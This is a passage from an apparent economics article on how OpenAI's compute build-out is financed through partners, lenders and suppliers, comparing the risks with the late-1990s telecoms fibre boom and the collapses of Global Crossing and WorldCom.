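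Other partners help by building the data centres and charging OpenAI for their use later. OpenAI then needs less cash at the start, but the partners have to raise it instead. Oracle has to pay for buildings and equipment before it receives most of the $300 billion it expects from OpenAI. Oracle's shares fell to their lowest level in more than three years on 4 December. If investors come to doubt that OpenAI will pay, raising money will cost Oracle more, and it may ask OpenAI for larger payments in advance. Those payments would increase OpenAI's cash burn when it could least afford them.

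#### Debt

Lenders have less reason than shareholders to care about growth. Someone who lends $1 billion at 9% receives $90 million a year in interest whether the borrower's user numbers double or stay the same, provided the borrower can pay. A bank may therefore prefer a lab with steady revenue to one with a billion new free users.

This doesn't help OpenAI much now. It loses money and has no official credit rating, which makes affordable loans hard to get, according to Kitson. Borrowing is also expensive for everyone. On 4 December even the American government was paying about 5% on ten-year debt, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. If OpenAI borrowed $50 billion at 9%, it would pay $4.5 billion a year in interest, a tenth of the cash it now burns annually.

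Lenders prefer to have something valuable they can seize if the borrower fails to pay. A data centre can serve as security, though its chips lose value quickly. This preference is one reason companies that own buildings and equipment owe much of the industry's debt.

Funding from suppliers, cloud companies and lenders isn't completely independent of users, because they all need somebody to pay for AI eventually. But that customer could be an insurance company or a software firm rather than a consumer, and the funding can continue for some years before it is clear whether customers will pay.

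### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies raised hundreds of billions of dollars to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Internet traffic was roughly doubling each year, but many in the industry believed it was doubling every 100 days. Over three years, that rate would have multiplied traffic by about 2,000, rather than by about eight.

Investors stopped paying after share prices collapsed in 2000. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and the much larger WorldCom followed in July. Yet internet traffic kept roughly doubling each year, and the share of American adults online rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005. This growth was far too slow to pay for what the companies had built, and most of the new fibre was still unused.

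The same could happen to a frontier lab. OpenAI could gain 100 million users next year and still run short of money if its revenue were far below $105 billion. People would probably keep using chatbots even then, because rivals would still offer them and a new owner could run OpenAI's existing models without paying to develop the next ones.

AI companies' computing capacity is in use, so they are not yet in the position of the fibre builders. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on extra capacity at short notice, which suggests that spare capacity was limited. But fibre lasts for decades, so those who bought bankrupt networks cheaply could wait for traffic to catch up. If demand for AI arrived five years late, the buildings and power lines would still be useful, but most of the chips would be due for replacement.

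Telecoms suppliers also financed their customers. Lucent, a leading American maker of network equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and other credit by 2000, and it lost heavily when many of them failed. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is in shares, so OpenAI never has to repay it and would not go bankrupt merely because the shares lost value. Companies such as CoreWeave are a closer parallel, because they have borrowed to buy chips and must repay their lenders even if the labs stop renting the chips.
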